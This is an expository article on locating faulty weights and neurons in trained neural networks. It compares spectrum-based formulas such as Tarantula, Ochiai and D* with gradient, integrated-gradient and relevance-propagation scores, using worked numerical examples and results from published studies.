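# Spectrum-based and gradient-based localisation of faulty weights in neural networks

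## What it means to locate a fault in a trained network

Fault localisation is the part of debugging that finds where in a system a wrong result comes from. In ordinary software, this is a place in the source code. A neural network's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, thousands to billions of numbers that an algorithm has adjusted on example data, so the fault would be located in a set of weights. Two families of methods try to identify that set. Spectrum-based methods, from software engineering, count how often each part of the network is in use when tests fail and when they pass. Gradient and attribution methods, from machine learning, calculate how strongly the network's error or output depends on each part.

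### What a network computes

A network consists of layers of neurons. Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, an early attempt to bring fault localisation to neural networks, explain that each neuron puts the signals it receives through a nonlinear function, called the activation function, and passes the outcome on to the next layer. Every connection between two neurons has a weight, which sets its strength. If neuron $i$ outputs $o_i$, and the connection from it to neuron $j$ in the next layer has weight $w_{ij}$, then neuron $j$ computes

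$$z_j = \sum_i w_{ij}\,o_i + b_j, \qquad o_j = \varphi(z_j),$$

where $b_j$ is a trained constant called the bias and $\varphi$ is the activation function. A common choice is ReLU, $\varphi(z)=\max(0,z)$, which lets positive sums through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Another is the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which squeezes any sum into the range between 0 and 1 without reaching either end. A ReLU neuron can therefore be completely off, and a sigmoid neuron cannot. In a classifier the last layer produces one score for each possible label, and the highest score wins.

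Training sets the weights. An algorithm runs labelled examples through the network and measures the error with a loss function $L$. One such function is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label: a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, a probability of 0.1 about 2.3. The algorithm then needs to know how the loss would change if each weight changed a little. That rate is the weight's loss gradient, and backpropagation computes it for all weights in one sweep from the output back towards the input, by the chain rule:

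$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial o_j}\cdot\varphi'(z_j)\cdot o_i .$$

Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples. The weights stay fixed after training, but anyone with access to the network can still compute gradients on new inputs, including inputs the network gets wrong.

### Spectrum-based localisation in ordinary software

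A program spectrum is a record of which parts of a program ran during each test. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (de Souza, Chaim and Kon, 2016) credits Collofello and Cousins with the first technique that used such records to locate faulty code. Tarantula, which followed in the early 2000s, coloured each statement by how often it ran in failing and in passing tests.

*VoxelSBFL* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026), a paper on predicting when robots will fail, gives a small example of a program that calculates a fee. The program adds 5 for priority orders. If the fee depends on the amount, it then adds a percentage, with separate branches for amounts above 200 and for smaller ones; otherwise it adds a flat 10. Block 5 mistakenly uses 0.20 instead of 0.10. Of five tests, the two with amounts above 200 fail and the other three pass. For each block, the table gives the number of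 failing tests that ran it (ef), passing tests that ran it (ep), failing tests that did not (nf) and passing tests that did not (np).

| Block | Code | ef | ep | nf | np | Tarantula score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `if priority` | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 3 |
| 2 | `fee += 5` | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.429 | 6 |
| 3 | `if amount_based` | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 3 |
| 4 | `if amount > 200` | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.750 | 2 |
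| 5 | `fee += 0.20 * amount` | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 6 | `fee += 0.10 * amount` | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.000 | 7 |
| 7 | `fee += 10` | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.000 | 7 |
| 8 | `return fee` | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 3 |

Tarantula's formula gives a block a higher score when a large share of the failing tests and a small share of the passing tests run it. Block 5 ran in both failing tests and no passing test, so it ranks first. Block 4 has no fault but ranks second because the program has to go through it to reach block 5. Blocks 1, 3 and 8 ran in every test, so their score of 0.5 doesn't help locate the fault. Adding more tests wouldn't change that score as long as every test runs these blocks.

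Even in ordinary software, for which it was designed, spectrum-based localisation gives an engineer a list of places to look. Hamparsomian and Chaim (2025), in *A Study on Different Spectra in Fault Localization*, applied Tarantula and a related formula, Ochiai, to 319 versions of programs with real bugs. Using records of which statements ran, both formulas ranked a faulty line first in only 3% of cases and among the first ten in 41%.

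### What changes in a network

Counting hits works on the fee program because different tests take different routes through the code. A neural network has almost no routes to compare, because the same few lines multiply, add and apply the activation function whatever the input. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that a single randomly picked input ran 100% of the code in most of the systems they tested. Every line would then have the same spectrum, and all of the code could be correct, since the faulty behaviour comes from the weights.

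Counting hits for neurons or weights restores some variation, but it requires a definition of a hit. Pei and colleagues treat a neuron as activated when its output exceeds a threshold, and by that measure the single input that ran all of the code activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. By contrast, *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that two inputs were enough to activate every neuron in LeNet-1, a small network that recognises handwritten digits, because its neurons fire on most inputs. How much a spectrum can distinguish therefore depends on the network and the threshold, which reduces a continuous output to a yes or no. As Pei and colleagues point out, a network has no explicit branches, and a neuron's influence on later neurons shrinks with its output and disappears only at zero. The weight $w_{ij}$ adds $w_{ij}o_i$ to the next neuron's sum, so nearly every weight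 contributes, often only slightly, to nearly every output.

Several weights can also share responsibility for one error. Suppose an output neuron computes $2a + 3b$ and the network raises an alarm when the sum exceeds 4. On an input with $a = b = 1$, the sum is 5 and the alarm is false. Lowering the first weight to 0.9, lowering the second to 1.9, or subtracting 0.6 from each would correct this. The failing input gives no reason to prefer one correction over another; only inputs that the network already handles correctly can provide one. Eniser and colleagues conclude that identifying a single defective neuron "has limited value", since a decision combines the effects of many, and their method returns a group of suspicious neurons.

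Some failures come from gaps in the training data. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Arachne*, a paper on a repair method of that name, trained a network to classify faces by gender on a collection with about ten male faces for every three female ones. It correctly classified 98.24% of the men and 86.86% of the women in test images. Training had worked as designed on the examples available, and no weight had broken. Bugs of omission in ordinary software are similar. Hamparsomian and Chaim cite a finding that the fix for 30% of real defects consists of adding code, because the existing statements are all correct but something is missing. For those cases they marked by hand the lines where the missing code could go. Nobody can mark the weights that the missing photographs should have affected. Changing weights may still help, and Sohn and colleagues gained about two percentage points on the women's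 faces that way, but this compensates for a gap in the data, and finding the weights that compensate best is a different task from finding the cause.

### Whether a trained network has faults

Software engineers distinguish faults, errors and failures. Under the IEEE standard that de Souza and colleagues follow, a fault is an incorrect step, process or data definition that a developer put into a program. An error is a wrong internal state caused by running the fault, and a failure occurs when the error reaches the output. A network that classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign has plainly failed, but it is much less clear that it contains a fault.

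Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, the first version of the Arachne paper, argue that a network's misbehaviour emerges from training, whereas people introduce the faults in code, and that a network's developers expect some misbehaviour. One of their traffic-sign classifiers gets 97.41% of test images right, so it misclassifies about one in 39, and such errors can occur without anyone having made a mistake. In the revised version, they accept that people introduce some faults in deep learning much as they do in code, for example by choosing the wrong kind of layer, but they keep the argument for the misclassifications that their method targets. They use the word "fault" for convenience and leave its philosophical status open.

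A weight in a trained network can be wrong only in relation to the other weights. If someone doubles the bias and all the weights leading into a ReLU neuron and halves all the weights leading out of it, the network computes exactly the same outputs as before. Eniser and colleagues describe suspicious neurons as ones whose weights "have not been calibrated correctly", which suggests that each weight has a correct value of its own, but it does not.

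"Fault" has a firmer meaning when there is a sound network to compare with. To test their localisation step, Sohn and colleagues planted a fault by adding random noise to one weight in a trained network until the outcome changed for at least 0.1% of the test inputs, so they knew which weight the step should find. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) makes a similar comparison for networks with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker has built in. It looks for neurons whose contribution to the output differs between the attacked network and its clean predecessor. It too uses "faulty neuron" as a label for notational consistency.

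A network that fails in the ordinary way has no earlier fault-free version to compare it with. The same is true of the networks in the first Arachne experiments, whose artificial faults came from stopping training early enough to keep accuracy under 90%. Those networks fail because their weights as a whole are unfinished. In such cases, the practical definition is that a weight is faulty if changing it would correct failing tests without breaking passing ones. Calling a weight faulty is then a prediction about repair, and several different sets of weights can qualify at once.

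*An empirical study of fault localisation techniques for deep neural networks* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2025) and *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) use "fault localisation" to mean the search for faults that people make in the program that trains a network, such as a wrong loss function or learning rate. *Deep4ge* (2026) contributes a collection of 14,227 training runs to the same field, of which 9,845 are faulty. The tools in this field advise a developer to change the training set-up and do not rank the weights of the finished network.

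### Three questions about a wrong decision

When a network misclassifies a stop sign, an engineer might ask which features of the image caused the error, which neurons or weights caused it, or which weights to change. The answers can lie in different places. A sticker on the sign may be the decisive feature, and neurons in the middle of the network that respond to stickers may carry its effect. The best correction may be in a later layer, where a small change restores the right label without changing how the network classifies other signs.

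*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attribution to input features, to internal components and to training examples. It also shows that all three rely on perturbation, gradients or linear approximation, which makes their results easy to confuse. The same kind of backward pass computes the gradient for a pixel and the gradient for a weight, but a heat map over the pixels does not show which weight to adjust. Attribution to training examples can score only examples that exist, which limits its use on the unbalanced face data, even though it seems the natural tool there.

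The weights most involved in a behaviour are not necessarily the best ones to change. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, completes correctly. They first located each fact by causal tracing, which adds random noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model loses the answer, then copies in the internal state of a few adjacent layers from an undisturbed run and measures how much of the lost probability returns. In one example about the Space Needle, the noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then edited one layer at a time to make the model assert a false alternative. Edits did not succeed best where tracing had found the fact. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was close to zero at most layers and −0.13 at layer 6.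 The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised that to 94.8%.

This is strong evidence against the assumption, but only for one case. The experiment compared whole layers, and the task was to insert new facts, so ranking single weights might still help to correct misclassifications. When Hase and colleagues changed the editing task to resemble the tracing procedure, the tracing results were somewhat related to editing success, but always picking an early-to-middle layer still worked better.

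Localisation may be a better guide to removing a behaviour than to replacing it. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) traces capabilities to attention heads, the components through which a language model draws on other parts of its text, and reports that disabling those heads removes the capability. *Where Identity Lives* (2026), on making models forget particular people, cautions that localisation "is not automatically an editing recipe" and adds further tests to causal tracing before choosing layers. The layers it selected were important for selective forgetting. Editing or further training also complicates localisation by changing the network. In *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), gradient-based methods were better at identifying in advance some of the components that would matter after an update.

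A spectrum records which neurons or weights were in use when tests failed, which is evidence that they were involved in the failures. A loss gradient shows how a small change in a weight would affect the error. This is closer to what someone repairing the network needs to know, but it holds only near the weight's current value.

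## How spectra score neurons and weights

DeepFault, a method by Eniser and colleagues, takes a trained image classifier, a set of labelled test images and a number *k*. It scores the classifier's hidden neurons, which are those between the input and output layers, and returns the *k* most suspicious.

### From activations to a ranked list

The method first runs every test image through the network and records the output of every hidden neuron. The image labels serve as the oracle, so a test passes if the network's top-scoring label is correct. A neuron has a hit on an image if its output exceeds a preset threshold. Each test therefore adds one to exactly one of the neuron's four counts (ef, ep, nf or np).

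Eniser and colleagues leave out the input neurons, which only hold pixel values and are always active. They also leave out the output neurons, arguing that these only add up weighted signals from the previous layer. The second exclusion is harder to defend, because the weights into the output layer are trained in the same way as all the others and can be just as bad. If one of these weights is bad, DeepFault can at best identify the hidden neuron at its other end.

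The counts are kept separately for each class because images of the same class tend to activate the same neurons. Suppose a network often misclassifies 8s and almost never misclassifies 1s. If the counts were pooled across digits, a neuron that responds to the double loop of an 8 would be active in many failing tests and would look suspicious even if it responded perfectly. Separate counts avoid this but leave few failures per digit. The most accurate digit classifier in the DeepFault experiments correctly classifies 96.6% of 10,000 test images, so it makes about 34 errors per digit.

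A formula then turns each neuron's four counts into a suspiciousness score, and DeepFault sorts the neurons and returns the top *k*. Ties are unavoidable, since all neurons active on every test have the same counts. DeepFault breaks them in favour of the neuron nearer the output, because deeper layers learn more meaningful representations of the input.

### Five formulas

DeepFault uses three formulas from software debugging: Tarantula, Ochiai and D*. *SpectAcle* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds Jaccard and Kulczynski2 in a method for networks that control machines. Both papers set the adjustable exponent in D* to 3. The number of failing tests is $F = ef + nf$, and the number of passing tests is $P = ep + np$.

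In this example, a network fails four of ten tests and passes the other six. Neuron A is active in three failing tests and one passing test, so its counts are ef = 3, ep = 1, nf = 1 and np = 5. Neuron B is active in all ten, so ef = 4, ep = 6, and nf and np are zero. Neuron C is active in only one test, which fails.

| Formula | Definition | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarantula | $\dfrac{ef/F}{ef/F + ep/P}$ | 0.82 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
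| Ochiai | $\dfrac{ef}{\sqrt{F\,(ef+ep)}}$ | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| D* (exponent 3) | $\dfrac{ef^{3}}{ep+nf}$ | 13.5 | 10.7 | 0.33 |
| Jaccard | $\dfrac{ef}{F+ep}$ | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Kulczynski2 | $\dfrac12\left(\dfrac{ef}{F}+\dfrac{ef}{ef+ep}\right)$ | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

All five formulas rank A above B, but they use different criteria. Tarantula compares two rates without accounting for how many tests each is based on, so C gets the maximum score from only one test. The other four formulas rank C last.

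Ochiai and Kulczynski2 both combine the share of failing tests in which the neuron is active with the share of tests activating the neuron that fail. Ochiai takes the geometric mean of the two shares and Kulczynski2 takes the ordinary average. For A both shares are 0.75, so both formulas give 0.75. For B the shares are 1 and 0.4, and Ochiai gives the lower score because the smaller share lowers a geometric mean more. Jaccard divides the number of failing tests in which the neuron is active by the number of tests that fail, activate the neuron, or both. The denominator of D* counts the tests that either fail or activate the neuron but not both, which is two for A and six for B. The exponent in its numerator gives more weight to neurons that are active in many failures.

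The agreement about A and B is fragile. With an exponent of 4, D* gives A 40.5 and B 42.7, which ranks the always-active neuron higher. More passing tests can also reverse the order. With 114 passing tests instead of six, the network is 96.6% accurate. If A is still active in one sixth of them, Kulczynski2 gives A 0.44 and B 0.52, because B is active in every failing test and so scores at least 0.5 however many passing tests it is active in. The other four formulas, with D* at exponent 3, still rank A higher. This case is realistic, since trained networks usually pass most of their tests, and in some of them most neurons are active most of the time.

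Op2, a sixth formula that researchers rate highly for ordinary software, ranks B first even on the original ten tests. The formula is $ef - ep/(P+1)$, which gives A 2.86 and B 3.14. The penalty for hits in passing tests is always below 1, so one more failing test with a hit always outweighs it. This makes sense in a program with a single bug, where every failing test must run the faulty statement, but in a network it favours neurons that are always on.

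### Where to set the threshold

All these scores depend on what counts as a hit. In *Fault localization of AI-enabled cyber–physical systems by exploiting temporal neuron activation*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) treat activation as only a heuristic for whether a neuron was involved, because networks lack the "crisp notion" of involvement that code provides.

The threshold can greatly change a neuron's spectrum. Suppose a neuron's outputs are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2 on the four failing tests, and 0.6, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 on the six passing tests. With a threshold of 0.5, it is active in three failing tests and one passing test, like A. With a threshold of 0.05, it is active in all ten tests, like B. With a threshold of 0.75, it is active in two failing tests and no passing ones, so Tarantula gives it the maximum score.

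With any positive threshold, a neuron's score can also change when the network's behaviour doesn't. The rescaling of a ReLU neuron described earlier doubles the neuron's output but leaves the network's answers the same. In the example, two of the passing outputs would rise from 0.3 to 0.6 and cross the threshold of 0.5, and the neuron's Ochiai score would fall from 0.75 to 0.61. A threshold of zero avoids this, because doubling a number doesn't change its sign, but it is useless for sigmoid neurons, whose outputs are always positive.

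Tactical, the method of Lyu, Li and colleagues, chooses a threshold by running the tests, recording the smallest and largest neuron outputs, and looking for a value between them. A higher threshold makes the criterion stricter. Alternatively, a neuron can count as active when its output is among the *k* largest in its layer. (This *k* is separate from the length of DeepFault's list.) This criterion removes the effect of differences in scale between layers, but not between neurons in the same layer. If *k* is too large, nearly every neuron is active and the spectra no longer distinguish them.

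Tactical deals with networks that act repeatedly, such as one that sets a car's acceleration in an adaptive cruise control system. Each test is a whole run, and the oracle is a safety specification, such as always keeping a minimum distance from the car ahead. No label gives the right acceleration at each moment. Lyu and colleagues therefore define eight ways for a neuron to count as active over a run. The simplest requires its output to exceed the threshold at some moment. Others require the output to stay high for a set period, to rise or fall by a certain amount within a period, or to rise or fall continuously throughout one. A neuron gets at most one hit per run.

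In a failing run, Tactical counts a neuron as active only if it fires before the violation begins, since later decisions cannot have caused the violation. This gives neurons less time to become active in failing runs than in passing ones. If a violation starts five seconds into a 50-second run, a neuron that fires briefly now and then has a tenth of the usual time to be counted as active, so its ef count will tend to be too low relative to its ep count. This bias does not affect neurons that are always or never active.

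### DeepFault's experiments

Eniser and colleagues tested DeepFault on six networks. Three classify handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and have between 18,680 and 27,420 trainable parameters (weights and biases). The other three are convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights across different parts of an image. They classify small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten categories, such as birds and cars, and have between 411,434 and 1,250,858 parameters.

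Nobody knew which neurons in these networks were faulty, if any were, so the researchers could not check the suspicious neurons against known faults. Instead, they used the suspicious neurons to construct new images from ones that the network classified correctly. For each suspicious neuron, they computed the gradient of its output with respect to every pixel, which shows how to alter the image to make the neuron more active. They averaged these gradients over the *k* neurons, multiplied the average by a step size and added the result to the image, limiting the change in each pixel to 10% of its range. This procedure is called gradient ascent. DeepFault does not use it to choose the neurons, which it selects using only the counts.

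For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen neurons, spread over the layers much like the suspicious ones. Matching the layers matters because targeting neurons in deeper layers was more likely to produce errors, and DeepFault's tie-breaking rule favours those layers. Each result for a formula is an average over 100 new images, ten per class, and each result for random choice is an average over 500 images from five runs. The table gives the percentage of the altered images that each network still classified correctly with *k* = 10.

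| Network (fully connected hidden layers) | Ordinary test accuracy | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 (5 of 30 neurons) | 96.6 | 23 | 20 | 23 | 75 |
| MNIST 2 (6 of 25) | 95.8 | 40 | 23 | 26 | 86 |
| MNIST 3 (8 of 20) | 95.0 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 87 |
| CIFAR 1 (4 of 128) | 70.1 | 20 | 16 | 90 | 79 |
| CIFAR 2 (2 of 256) | 72.6 | 47 | 47 | 100 | 84 |
| CIFAR 3 (1 of 512) | 76.1 | 62 | 88 | 92 | 91 |

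On the digits, all three formulas found neurons that caused far more errors than random ones. Part of the gap at *k* = 10 probably comes from averaging the image changes for the ten neurons. Unrelated neurons need different changes, so the average raises none of them much, whereas the suspicious neurons tend to rise together. With Tarantula on the CIFAR-10 networks, images designed to raise the ten most suspicious neurons also raised 89% of the top fifty. Using a single neuron is fairer because it involves no averaging. With *k* = 1, accuracy on the first digit network was 26% for Tarantula, 16% for Ochiai and 20% for D*, against 59% for random choice, but on the second network it was 50% for D* and 49% for random choice.

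On CIFAR-10, D* did not beat random choice for any *k*. Eniser and colleagues link this to which neurons it picked. In the third network, D* picked mostly neurons in early layers, while Tarantula did not. Early layers process simple features and have less direct influence on the decision.

Another possible reason is the way they constructed the images. With *k* = 50, gradient ascent raised the outputs of only 70% of the neurons that D* had picked, compared with 94% for Tarantula and 91% for Ochiai, so the experiment was a poorer test of D*'s choices. The comparison isn't quite even for Tarantula either. On CIFAR-10, the largest change to any pixel averaged 19.4 brightness levels out of 255 for Tarantula's images and 11.6 for the random ones. Larger changes cannot explain the whole effect, though, because Ochiai achieved similar error rates to Tarantula on the first two CIFAR-10 networks with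 an average of only 7.8.

The experiment shows that the network makes errors when images are altered to activate the suspicious neurons strongly. This is evidence that the neurons influence the network's decisions, but it doesn't support Eniser and colleagues' conclusion that the neurons' weights are "insufficiently trained". For example, a neuron might respond to closed loops and help a network tell an 8 from a 3. If someone alters a 3 until this neuron fires strongly, the network may well read an 8, even if every weight into and out of the neuron is as good as it could be. Any neuron with a strong effect on the decision is likely to behave this way, whether or not it contributed to the original failures.

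Random neurons are a weak baseline for this question because on average they have less influence on the output. A more demanding comparison would use the neurons with the strongest effect on the output, chosen without looking at which tests fail. If those caused just as many errors, the spectra would have added nothing. Planted faults offer a more direct check. For the Tactical experiments, Lyu and colleagues created 3,504 faulty versions of control systems whose networks had between 50 and 675 weights, and they report that Tactical could locate the faults. This supports using neuron spectra to find faults in small controllers, but it is weaker evidence about large classifiers whose errors come from ordinary training.

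### Failures that mask one another

DeepFault separates images by their true class but pools all the errors within each class. It treats a 3 misclassified as an 8 and a 3 misclassified as a 5 as the same kind of failing test. Different neurons may cause the two errors, and pooling can then hide those neurons. In *What to Blame?*, Duran, Zhang and colleagues (2021) examine how finely fault localisation should divide a network's failures.

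Suppose a network classifies 200 images of 3s, getting 160 right and misreading 20 as 8s and 20 as 5s. Neuron A is active for all 20 images misread as 8s, none of those misread as 5s, and 16 of the passing tests. Neuron B is active more often, in 15 errors of each kind and 40 passing tests. When the errors are pooled, Ochiai gives A a score of 0.53 and B a score of 0.57. A scores lower, even though it was active for every image misread as an 8, because the images misread as 5s count as 20 failures in which it was inactive. If those images are left out, A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.45.

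Separating the errors by kind can therefore help when they have different causes, but it leaves few examples of each. Ten classes allow 90 kinds of misclassification. The most accurate digit network in the DeepFault experiments makes about 340 errors on its test set, an average of fewer than four of each kind, and with so few failures a Tarantula score of 1 may be a coincidence. The least accurate CIFAR-10 network makes about 2,990 errors, an average of 33 of each kind. The method suits networks that fail often, or a particular misclassification that recurs often.

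### Repair by adjusting suspicious neurons

If suspicious neurons contribute to errors, changing them should help the network. Rashedi and Schupp (2024), in *Repairing neural networks for image classification problems using spectrum-based fault localization*, try this without further training. They compute neuron spectra, lower the activation values of especially suspicious neurons and raise those of less suspicious ones, in a single pass. They want to avoid long runs of gradient descent, which can overfit the network to its training examples and make it less accurate on new ones.

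In two scenarios, mean accuracy rose by 0.68 and 0.46 percentage points. One model gained 15.73 points, so it was at most 84.27% accurate beforehand. These results are more direct evidence about faults than DeepFault's altered images, because the repair changes the network itself and improves its accuracy on the task. But the repair turns some neurons down and others up at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the suspicious neurons.

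Rashedi and Schupp generate adversarial inputs, which are slightly altered inputs that a network gets wrong. The Fast Gradient Sign Method, a standard way to do this, needs a lot of memory, so they use DeepFault's spectra to restrict the calculation to part of the network. This use is closer to what DeepFault's experiments demonstrated, because it depends only on whether pushing a neuron causes errors, not on whether the neuron's weights are wrong.

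Lowering a neuron's activation is also an imprecise way to change weights. If neuron $i$ sends $o_i$ along a connection with weight $w_{ij}$, halving $o_i$ has the same effect on the next layer as halving $w_{ij}$ and all the neuron's other outgoing weights. In the first MNIST network, where each hidden layer has 30 neurons, a typical hidden neuron has 30 outgoing weights. If only one of them is too large, lowering the neuron's activation to correct it makes the other 29 wrong. To change only the faulty weight, an engineer needs a score for each weight.

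### Why a weight is never simply on or off

Weights almost always contribute something. If a weight's spectrum counted the tests that use the weight, as in software, nearly every weight would have a hit in every test, like neuron B. Contributions of exactly zero are especially rare in the DeepFault networks because they use leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU that multiplies negative sums by 0.01 instead of turning them into zero.

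One could instead count a weight as in use whenever the neuron it comes from is active. All of a neuron's outgoing weights would then have the same spectrum, and the ranking could not separate the one bad weight from the 29 good ones. Requiring the neurons at both ends to be active would separate them, but without regard to how much each weight affects the result. A weight of 0.001 between two active neurons would count as in use despite contributing almost nothing, while a large negative weight that kept the second neuron inactive would not count, even though it may have decided the outcome.

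A threshold on the size of $w_{ij}o_i$ comes closer to a useful definition of a hit, because this product is what the weight contributes to the neuron. But the threshold does not account for the neuron's other inputs. A contribution of 0.5 matters a great deal if they add up to 0.1 and very little if they add up to 50. Even when the contribution dominates the neuron, the neuron may barely affect the network's output. A useful definition has to account for both, which is why Lyu and colleagues, in *SpectAcle*, count a weight as "executed" only when its forward impact is among the largest in its layer.

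## How gradients and attribution score weights

A weight's loss gradient is a chain-rule product that accounts for the neuron the weight leads into and everything after it. Computing it requires a label for each test input but no threshold, because the product uses the actual size of the signal arriving along the connection.

### The loss gradient of one weight

The sign of the gradient shows which way to move the weight to reduce the loss. If the gradient is 0.3, raising the weight by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.003, and lowering it by 0.01 lowers the loss by about the same amount. The size of the gradient, called the weight's saliency, shows how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the weight. A weight with high saliency may already be close to a good value.

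In the earlier false-alarm example, where an output neuron computes $2a+3b$, the gradient of the sum with respect to each weight is the input that the weight multiplies. With $a=b=1$, both gradients are 1, so they don't distinguish between the weights. With $a=1$ and $b=0.7$, the sum is 4.1, still just above the alarm level of 4, and the gradients are 1 and 0.7, so changing the first weight now affects the sum more than changing the second by the same amount.

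Failing tests usually produce larger gradients than passing ones, so gradient-based localisation emphasises failures even if nobody sorts the tests first. Most classifiers convert their scores into probabilities with softmax. If the right label then has probability $p$, the derivative of the loss with respect to that label's score is $p-1$. This is −0.001 for a confident correct answer with $p=0.999$, and −0.9 for an error with $p=0.1$. The derivatives for the other labels also shrink as $p$ approaches 1, and backpropagation multiplies all of them into the gradients of earlier weights.

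Gradients can also miss a faulty weight. When a ReLU neuron is off, the slope of its activation function is zero, so every weight leading into it has a gradient of zero. One of those weights may be a large negative number that switched the neuron off and so caused the error.

### Weight times gradient

Removing a weight means setting it to zero, which changes it by $-w$. Multiplying this change by the gradient gives a first-order estimate of the effect on the loss:

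$$L(0)-L(w)\approx -w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}.$$

If a weight is 2 and its gradient is 0.3, setting the weight to zero should lower the loss by about 0.6, which suggests that the weight is doing harm. If the gradient is −0.3, the loss should rise by about 0.6, which suggests that the weight is helping.

*Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) shows that the same product measures sensitivity to relative changes. Raising this weight by 1% would raise the loss by about $0.01\times 2\times 0.3=0.006$. The product therefore has an advantage over the plain gradient. It stays the same under the ReLU neuron rescaling described earlier, which doubles the incoming weights and halves their gradients without changing the network's outputs.

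The estimate assumes that the loss is linear between $w$ and zero. If the loss is actually $0.85+0.15(w-1)^2$, then at $w=2$ the loss is 1 and the gradient is 0.3, so the estimate predicts a loss of 0.4 after removal. The actual loss at $w=0$ is 1. Reducing the weight does lower the loss at first, as the gradient indicates, but the minimum is at $w=1$, and the loss rises back to 1 as the weight goes from there to zero.

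Interactions between weights cause a different error. Suppose two weights each contribute 1 to a sum, and the network's output is the sum or 1, whichever is smaller. Removing either weight leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. Both gradients are zero, so the estimates are correct for each weight alone and wrong for the pair. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, derive the missing terms from the second derivatives of the loss, with one set for the curvature along each weight and another for pairs of weights. They point out that these terms aren't necessarily small when only a few weights change.

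Scores from many tests also need to be combined, and the result depends on whether their signs are kept. If removing a weight would raise the loss by 0.5 on half the tests and lower it by 0.5 on the other half, the signed average is 0 and the average of the absolute values is 0.5. The signed average is the better guide to whether removal would help overall, while the absolute average shows how much removal would disturb the network's behaviour in either direction.

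### Integrated gradients

A gradient also misses an effect that has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with the function $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which equals $\min(x,1)$. At $x=2$ the function is flat and its gradient is 0, although raising $x$ from 0 to 2 has raised the output from 0 to 1. Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$. It then multiplies the average by the distance that each input variable has moved:

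$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in output. The attributions always add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline, a property called completeness. For images, a common baseline is a black picture, and 20 to 300 gradient calculations usually approximate the integral well enough.

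*Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) extends the method from inputs to the neurons of a hidden layer. As the input moves from the baseline to its actual value, each neuron's output changes. The neuron's attribution is the sum of these small changes, each multiplied by the gradient at that point.

For a single weight, one can keep the input fixed, move the weight from a reference value to its present value, and average the gradient along the way. In the curved-loss example, the gradient rises steadily from −0.3 at $w=0$ to 0.3 at $w=2$. Its average is zero, which correctly shows that removing the weight does not change the loss. Weight times gradient failed in this example because it used only the gradient at $w=2$.

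Integration can also give a nonzero score to a weight whose neuron is off. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 1 from its other inputs and a signal of 1 through a weight of −3. The sum is −2, so the neuron is off and the gradient with respect to the weight is 0. As the weight moves from 0 to −3, the neuron's output falls from 1 to 0 over the first third of the path and then stays at 0. The gradient therefore averages one third, and multiplying by −3 gives −1, which is the change in output that the weight caused.

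The reference is hard to choose. Zero makes sense for a single weight, but a path that moves all the weights from zero together passes through networks that compute nothing useful. An earlier version of the same network, if one exists, is a more natural starting point.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced another way to divide up an output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score for one label and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Each neuron passes its share, its relevance, to the neurons that feed it. Under the common ε-rule, which *An accuracy-aware extension to LRP-based pruning for CNNs* (2025) describes, neuron $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ in proportion to what each connection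 contributes:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{o_i w_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j .$$

If two connections contribute 3 and 1 and the neuron's relevance is 2, they receive 1.5 and 0.5 when ε is zero. If they contribute 5 and −4 instead, the contributions sum to only 1, so the connections receive 10 and −8, both much larger in magnitude than the neuron's relevance. Setting ε to 1 reduces these to 5 and −4, but they then sum to 1, so half of the relevance is lost.

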